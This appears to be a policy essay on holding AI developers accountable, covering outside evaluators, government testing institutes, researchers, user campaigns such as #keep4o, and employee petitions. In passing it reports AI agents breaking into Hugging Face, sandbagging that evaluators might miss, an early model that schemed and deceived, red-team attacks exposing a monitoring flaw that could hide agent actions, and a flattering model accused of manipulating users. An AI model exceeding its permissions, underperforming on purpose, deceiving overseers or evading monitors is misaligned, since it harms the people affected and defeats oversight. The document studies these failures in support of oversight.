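
| Stage | Audit of a listed company | Certification of an airliner | Outside evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Shareholders or a committee of the board | The law, which names a public authority | Usually the developer |
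| What the examiner may see | The company's books, by legal right | Designs, test results and factories, by legal right | What the developer agrees to show |
| Which standard applies | Published accounting rules | Published safety rules | The evaluator's own questions, or the developer's own policy |
| Who receives the report | Shareholders and the public | The authority itself | The developer, then often the public in a shorter form |
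| Who must act on a bad finding | The company, under company and securities law | The maker and the airlines, if the authority orders it | Nobody, unless a contract or a regulator says so |

An auditor who finds a company's accounts sound except in one respect gives a "qualified" opinion. This opinion has legal effects, even though it is not an order. A British company that wants to pay a dividend based on those accounts first needs the auditor's written statement on whether the problem affects the dividend's legality. American securities regulators generally refuse to accept accounts with such an opinion, so a listed company that files them has not met its reporting duty. In Hohfeld's terms, the auditor has a power, because the auditor's choice of opinion changes what the company is allowed to do.

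Aviation authorities can go further and ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people and regulators in China and Europe had already grounded it. The agency had the authority it needed, but it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about the aircraft, and had left many of the certification checks to Boeing's own employees.

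These arrangements took a long time to build. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern financial auditing to an 1844 British law that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Mökander concludes from the history of safety inspections that "no audit is stronger than the institutions backing it".

For AI, the European Commission comes closest to combining outside testing with the power to act on the results, since it can appoint experts to test a model and can then restrict its sale. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act does not require independent external audits of all AI systems. American law is weaker. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly.

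### Evaluators whom developers invite

Invited evaluators have the right to examine a developer's systems because the developer has agreed to it, and outsiders have reason to listen to them because they know the subject. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call any examiner with a contract an "internal" auditor, even if it is a separate organisation. The contract does determine much about an evaluator's position, though the label sounds unfair to people who pride themselves on their independence.

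Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, has tested AI systems for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its 2026 publications cover pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and attempts to defeat each company's system for monitoring its own agents. METR's access used to be limited. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing.

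After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, carried out the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that OpenAI had planned for two days, and that the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

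OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. METR can fund its own work, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs developers to give it access for future evaluations.

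Other evaluators depend on money from the developers they evaluate. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, working inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter with more than 200 signatures, evaluators object to such ties. Financial auditors have had similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were discredited the following year.

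Evaluators' terms of access have improved since September, when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised them employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, six METR staff got desks, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but cannot veto the findings. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish.

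OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against the company. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), noting that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Evaluators who meet only those staff may never hear from employees who have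 raised concerns.

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Evaluators who move between laboratories could carry secrets to a rival, and they can be careless. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an outsider had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, through a badly protected web application. METR believes nobody reached sensitive material, but a developer that hands over its weights still has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its judgement.

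How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so they do not establish how much access a test of Claude requires. They suggest that when a company will not give access to its model's internals, evaluators can sometimes negotiate for more queries instead.

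The number of queries also matters in the drain case. An auditor who asked the chatbot about the drain 50 times would have a 36% chance of missing a fault that appears in one in 50 answers. With 200 queries, the chance falls below 2%.

Evaluators are also less reliably competent than their reputation suggests. The Hugging Face team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on whether models scheme against their users, saying that it relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Evaluators' findings still have value, but these problems are a reason to want a second opinion before anyone withdraws a model because of them.

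### Government testing institutes

Government institutes have a better claim to speak for the public because elected governments set them up. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not need developers as clients. But politicians can direct them, and in practice they have also depended on developers' cooperation.

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before release with developers' agreement and has no statutory power to demand access. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, which worried the British government (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). It later emerged that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the British until American officials considered the models secure.

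The US government reversed its position in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who was confident of access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute had lost its access without doing anything wrong, and it could not enforce access because no law entitled it to the models.

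The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its first agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because testers cannot otherwise tell what a model would do without its safeguards. CAISI's announcement used the phrase "voluntary product improvements", which fairly describes the most it can obtain on its own.

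Politics has affected the centre several times. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a report that staff had been told to prioritise reducing ideological bias in models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts that a new director, Collin Burns, had to leave after four days in 2026 because White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up shares in the company to take the job. An administration may choose its own officials, but when it is also in a legal fight with Anthropic, the public has less reason to trust the centre's test results if they are bad for Anthropic's models or good for a competitor's.

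Secrecy makes this worse. In August the administration told selected companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* quotes one critic who called the arrangement "de facto licensing". In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. The threshold for failing should be public, but the exact test questions can reasonably stay secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them.

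### Researchers and journalists whom nobody invited

Uninvited investigators can study a product that is on sale without asking permission, provided they follow the law and the terms of service. They can ask questions that a developer would never put in a contract, and their findings deserve attention if the evidence is good. However, they usually see only what a customer sees, and the company can close their accounts.

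Outside auditors have still had an effect. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested newer versions, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of about 31%. Microsoft and IBM may have been improving their products anyway, but the comparison with Amazon suggests that naming them helped.

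Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, law firms and other fields. They concluded that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### What changed after the findings

Invited evaluators have got faults fixed. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in the summer of 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the patches. The public received a broad summary rather than the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

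Evaluators' findings can also change what a developer tells the public. METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR noted that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the text along the lines discussed in the review.

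Cancelled releases are much harder to find. The nearest case is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Apollo's advice may well have made the model safer, but Anthropic alone decided whether the fix was good enough, whereas a financial auditor can withhold a clean opinion on a company's final accounts.

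Developers may quietly delay models after a bad result, so outsiders probably underestimate the evaluators' influence. But the fastest withdrawals came after a finding reached someone with power over distribution. Amazon's report on Fable 5 went to the White House, and the model was offline the next day. Journalists published findings about Talkie, and Apple removed it within two days.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, an external auditor is to check each company's controls, and an independent committee of its board is to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditor or which standard applies.

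### Standards boards, licensed verifiers and safe harbours

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. A similar board could help AI auditors, who now negotiate with each developer separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. An auditor could refuse bad terms more easily if the board required every competitor to refuse them too. The paper itself proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information and different levels of assurance.

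Someone would have to write the standards for these audits. In July 2026 a network of government institutes finished its first guide for outside evaluators, which mainly covers automated tests of what models can do (NAAIMES, 2026). Experts can settle how to count dangerous answers, but a legislature, or an agency answerable to one, should decide how many to tolerate. People also tend to do no more than minimum rules on independence require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) finds that New York City's law on auditing hiring software for bias creates an incentive to do only the minimum.

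*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that Malta's technology regulator is responsible by statute for the quality and integrity of audits. This is a useful precedent for supervising auditors, though Malta does not supervise a company the size of OpenAI.

Another proposal is for governments to license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. Competition should produce better methods than a single agency would, and verifiers can pay salaries that attract good engineers. But competition could also make verifiers lenient. If five verifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all five has a 41% chance of getting a pass. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached would help, and having a public body assign the verifier would help more.

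Some versions would also protect certified developers from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 originally proposed in 2025. Certification is reasonable evidence that a developer took care, but it should not end the neighbour's claim for her hospital costs, since she had no say in who certified the chatbot.

Uninvited researchers mostly want protection from the companies they study. In March 2024 more than 200 of them signed a letter asking developers for a "safe harbor", as ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported. They feared that testing a model's safeguards would get their accounts banned or get them sued. A promise not to punish good-faith testing places little burden on a developer. Someone who wants the recipe for a poison could pretend to be a researcher, so the protection should apply only to people who report flaws privately and publish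 nothing dangerous. It would not give researchers any more access to the models, including their weights.

Employees who talk to evaluators may also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn much less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

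### Whether an auditor should hold a veto

Suppose the auditor in the drain case had found the fault a week before the chatbot's release. It could have kept the neighbour out of hospital if it had the power to veto the release. Otherwise, it could only have warned the company, which had a launch date to meet and good reason to hope the problem was small.

Auditors already have access to the company, understand the model and can act the same day, while public authorities are slow. In November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, months after the companies disclosed the first ones.

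Expertise does not entitle an auditor such as METR to give developers orders. METR is not elected, and it does not answer to the people who want to use a model, though a veto would affect all of them. Even a good auditor's vetoes would often be wrong. If 20 of 1,000 releases were dangerous, an auditor that caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly objected to 5% of the rest would block 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its vetoes would be mistakes.

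A veto would also give developers a stronger incentive to capture the auditor. A developer will accept a strict auditor more readily if the auditor can only write an unwelcome report than if it can stop a product. If the developer hires the auditor, it will look for one that rarely blocks a release. An auditor that has approved a release also has a reason to play down problems that appear later, since it would be criticising its own decision.

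A temporary hold would keep most of the speed without giving the auditor the final decision. If the auditor found that a model broke a published limit, the developer would have to wait, say, ten working days before releasing it. The auditor would send its evidence to a public authority, which could let the hold lapse or extend it, with reasons and a right of appeal. Most of the 49 mistaken objections would then delay a release by two weeks. A delay before release also disrupts the public less than a withdrawal, because no clinic relies on the model yet.

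The scheme needs an authority that can decide within ten days, and few countries have one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants an international authority modelled on drug control, to which companies would have to submit evidence of benefits and harms before release (Libnanews' *AI*). Such a body could use auditors' findings as a drug agency uses trial results, and take responsibility for the decision.

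A developer can give its auditor a veto by contract. The auditor would need no public mandate, because it would only be holding the company to a promise about its own product. The veto would mean little if the company could replace the auditor after the first objection, so the contract should run for several years, and the developer should have to publish its reasons for ending it early.

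## Users, workers and campaigners without legal powers

People who object to an AI system usually learn about it too late to ask for a veto, as an auditor can before signing a contract, and many have no contract at all. They start petitions, write open letters or protest outside an office, and the company decides whether to answer.

### How institutions answer public demands

Pi and colleagues built their sample of disputes by searching a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and adding cases from news reports and two earlier studies. Of the 87 candidates, they kept only those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution, which ruled out manifestos and general online argument. They stopped when new cases no longer revealed new patterns, and ended up with 43.

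The challengers were people whom a system had harmed, public-interest groups, unions and groups of employees, and regulators that could not enforce their own decisions, such as those that fined Clearview AI. Many of their opponents were not AI developers but schools, welfare offices or police forces that used the software. The institutions responded in six main ways:

| Response | Example | What followed |
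|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" after it misled a customer about a fare | A tribunal made the airline compensate the customer |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at an eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The charity suspended the chatbot once others confirmed the bad advice |
| Restrict the challenge | Google's cloud contract with Israel bars it from withdrawing the service | Staff protests since 2021 have not ended the contract |
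| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" after it lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades | The British government dropped it within days |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for Medicaid care budgets a trade secret | A 2017 settlement required a new formula, which the state still had not fully introduced by 2026 |
| Concede a little or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers | It continued the monitoring during the appeal |

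According to the study's table of outcomes, institutions abandoned the disputed system or plan in 16 cases. In another 14, they repaired the system, paid compensation or changed a policy. The remaining 13 cases had produced no substantial result or were still undecided.

The true success rate of such demands may be well below 70%, because successful campaigns may be more likely to make the news. Suppose 100 of 1,000 campaigns succeed, and the news covers all 100 successes but only 45 of the 900 failures. A sample collected from the news would then have a success rate of 69%, although the true rate was 10%. The two earlier studies also covered decisions to discontinue algorithms, so cases that ended this way were more likely to enter the sample.

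Across these cases, challengers won quickly when the harm was immediate, one institution had clearly caused it, and that institution could easily switch to an alternative. Junior doctors at Stanford's hospital, for example, protested after an algorithm for allocating Covid-19 vaccines left them out, and the hospital stopped using it within days. Challengers did badly when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened something the institution very much wanted. Publicity and allies helped, but could not replace a court that could enforce its decisions.

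How the challengers framed their demand mattered too. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care it had cut argued that they had no fair chance to contest the cuts, and this argument got them the settlement. Pi and colleagues identified these factors after they knew how each case had ended, so the factors need testing on other disputes.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Most of those cases concerned systems that people wanted to stop, but users of GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to keep it running. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many people loved its warm manner. That warmth could turn into flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model far too agreeable.

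On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. This fits the pattern of quick wins, because OpenAI had plainly caused the loss and could easily switch the model back on. Some of the protesters were also paying customers who could leave.

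Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about rights. But the study can show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to appear together, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

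The second time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it did not bring the model back. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February, saying that newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts that at roughly 800,000 people.

ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* reports that campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, saying that free users could not select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5. They have a point about free users. If only one user in twenty could select the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority.

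After February the campaigners asked for less and less. A petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures by October, while one asking OpenAI to publish the weights for research had only 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked for the weights, or at least a promise not to delete them. ITHome reports that OpenAI has not responded. Programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's paid interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says this access will end in January 2027.

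### Notice, explanation and continued access

A larger study suggests that users demanded explanations or accountability about as often as they demanded the model itself. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, 12% wanted a fairer transition, and 1% wanted compensation or a similar remedy. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it classified the demands. The average account also posted about ten times, so a few enthusiasts may have had a large effect on the results.

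OpenAI had encouraged these users to rely on the product, so it owed them notice. In August it gave them no time to prepare. The fifteen days it gave in 2026 were enough to save old conversations but not to rebuild a business around a different model. A developer that retires a model only because it is old can easily give three months' notice.

OpenAI gave no safety reason when it explained why it was retiring GPT-4o. The company had earlier presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to create unhealthy emotional reliance, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions. If these concerns influenced the decision, OpenAI should have said so, because users could then have argued about the evidence. They had little to say against the usage figure OpenAI cited, since only the company could check it.

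Most users could not claim a right to continued access. Nobody had promised them GPT-4o forever, and keeping an old model running uses computers and staff that could serve other customers. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI those resources, but the company could never take the model back. The coalition points out that in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous behaviour, but those ratings do not cover emotional harm, the subject of the lawsuits. The request not to delete the weights is much easier to grant, because storing a file costs little and leaves every other option open.

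Users had a stronger complaint in September 2025, when they noticed that ChatGPT sometimes moved emotional conversations to another model even though they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced such a system earlier that month, and its head of ChatGPT confirmed the switching after users complained. A customer who selects one model and gets another should see a notice in the conversation itself, just as a patient should be told when a pharmacist substitutes a medicine. This holds even if the switch may have been sensible for someone in distress.

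### Attachment and safety measures

In China, a government rule that took effect on 15 July 2026 led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to remove their AI companion apps, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule forbids AI services from manipulating users' feelings in ways that lead to poor decisions, or encouraging extreme emotions in minors. Apps must warn people against relying on them too much, and may no longer aim to replace social interaction.

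One user, Li Linlin, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and did not get to say goodbye. Others uninstalled the companies' apps in protest, urged people to call the companies, or uploaded old chats elsewhere to try to recreate their companions.

These users could complain to the companies or to the government. As Stanciuc describes it, the rule does not ban companions for adults outright, so the companies may have removed more than they had to. If so, users could fairly ask them why warnings and age checks were not enough. But the companies could not set the rule aside, and Chinese users cannot vote out the officials who wrote it. Some users suspect that the government really wants people to find human partners and have children. A good way for the government to answer them would have been to publish the evidence of harm.

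Losing an AI companion can hurt badly, whatever one thinks the companion is. A company that retires one should take reasonable steps to reduce the pain, such as announcing the date and letting people save their conversations. But users' attachment does not show that the product is safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Their attachment could then be a sign that the product is unsafe.

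This argument is dangerous if officials or companies use it to dismiss every complaint, because strong objections then become a reason not to listen. It is fairer to ask whether an objection would still be convincing if it came from someone with no attachment to the model. "I love it" would not be, but ITHome relays a report that some autistic people used GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. A doctor who had never used the model could take that seriously and test whether its successor does the job as well.

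The answer also depends on who is at risk. If an AI companion encourages some teenagers to harm themselves, adults' affection for it cannot justify leaving it available to teenagers. A ban is much harder to justify if the only people at risk are adults who understand the danger and want to continue. But someone in the middle of a delusion may not understand the danger, and a company cannot always tell which users are delusional.

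### Campaigns to stop development

Other campaigners want companies to stop building more powerful models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to pause the largest training runs for six months, and none did. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic stop developing artificial general intelligence until safety rules were in place. Pi and colleagues found no report that Anthropic had talked to him.

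In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

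One ground for these demands is the number of people who support them. The statement discussed in plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) has at least 71,390 signatures, about nine for every million people alive, but signatures don't show how many people oppose it. A poll is better evidence of public opinion, and a commenter on the post cites one in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while only 5% supported the present course.

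Such a majority is a strong reason for legislators to act, but it does not give the campaigners authority over a company. If numbers alone gave that authority, GPT-4o's 800,000 daily users could have overruled everyone who signed the statement. The statement avoids part of this problem because it calls for a prohibition, which only governments can impose, and citizens are entitled to ask their own government for one. Reichstadter instead made his demand directly to a company.

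His own exposure to the risk is a better basis for his demand. Anyone whom Anthropic's work could kill has a personal claim to precautions and an explanation, so the company should have replied to him, even if it had good reasons to refuse the pause.

Other people are exposed to diseases that better AI might cure, so his exposure does not settle how long a pause should last. The hunger strike shows that he is sincere, but it does not strengthen his claim, because a person could starve just as sincerely for faster development. A company that gave in to hunger strikes would also let whoever was willing to suffer most decide its policy.

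Campaigners also speak for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as young children and future generations. Someone should, since these people may have the most to lose, but they did not choose their representatives. A court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for a child and replace one who does it badly, but nobody has that power over a campaigner who misjudges what people in 2100 will want. Campaigners can therefore point out dangers to future people, but they cannot agree to a deal on their behalf. The same limit applies to those who want better treatment for AI models, a demand that also appears in Wu's categories. Even if GPT-4o had interests, its fans could only guess at them, and they had their own reasons to want it back.

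An accident did more than any of these campaigns to interrupt development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its own training, and Sam Altman said that developers might have to "pace" their progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The harm had already happened, and it was clear which company had caused it.

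### Employees between inside and outside

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it.

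Executives who ask outsiders to make their companies slow down say that a developer that did so alone would fall behind less careful rivals, so they need a way to check that everyone is slowing down together. This is a good reason to want a regulator, but a weaker excuse for not publishing more safety evidence, which they could do without waiting for anyone.

Ordinary employees have less control over what their company does, but they can refuse to help. In 2018 more than 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Similar protests against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel, failed. Google could let Maven expire, whereas leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking an agreement. This again suggests that an institution is more likely to give way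 when doing so is easy.

In the dispute over Claude, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms as well, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Employees have more to back up such a demand than campaigners do. They know what their company is building and may share responsibility for it. Their contracts normally let the company choose its products, so they cannot insist that it drop one. But they can refuse to work on weapons, at the risk of their jobs, and if enough skilled employees refuse, the company may have to reconsider.

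People can also lose their jobs for speaking out. In akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories are anonymous. They may have feared their employers or just wanted privacy.

The law protects some workers who report a danger. California's SB 53 covers staff who handle serious safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. These developers may not punish them for warning a manager or the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to their employer or to an authority and, in limited circumstances, people who go public.

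SB 53 does not protect most engineers, and it does not mention warnings to journalists or outside evaluators. It might therefore give little help to the two people who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contacts with evaluators. These laws are meant to get a whistleblower's warning to someone who may have the power to act on it, and they do not oblige a company to do what the whistleblower asks.

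### Giving outsiders a formal voice

Developers sometimes consult outsiders before anyone protests. Anthropic and Meta have run such exercises, and OpenAI has funded research into democratic ways of governing AI. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews suggesting that commercial laboratories mostly hold quick consultations on narrow questions, after the company has decided what to build.

Companies' reasons for consulting outsiders help to explain this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents, which recommended involving outsiders partly to share decision-making power with them. It then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies mainly involved outsiders to please customers and comply with the law. Most of the sample came from a paid research platform, so the results are weak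 evidence about the largest developers in particular. Still, a company that consults people to increase sales has little reason to ask whether it should sell the product at all.

Meta's Oversight Board is more independent than a consultation. One of its founding members describes how it works in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta. For example, when Meta took down an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities, the board overturned the decision and Meta reversed course. The board's 21 members now choose their own successors, though Meta picked many of the first members.

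But Meta can ignore the board's broader recommendations. A committee tracks whether the company follows them, and the founding member wants the board to report directly to Meta's directors as well. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for the board. The founding member says this has not affected the board's independence, though a member is not the best judge of that.

Restoring one video costs Meta almost nothing. A board that could stop an AI developer from releasing its best model might cost the developer billions, so the developer would have a much stronger motive to weaken it. According to the same article, Anthropic in February 2026 dropped its pledge not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, explaining that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no recourse except to complain.

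A developer could start with smaller decisions that it would be less tempted to take back. It could commit, in its contracts with paying users, to give three months' notice before it retires a model, unless safety requires it to act faster. An independent panel chosen partly by users could then examine the evidence for any exception and order the company to restore access if there was no real emergency. GPT-4o's users would still have lost the model, but would have had until the end of April to prepare.
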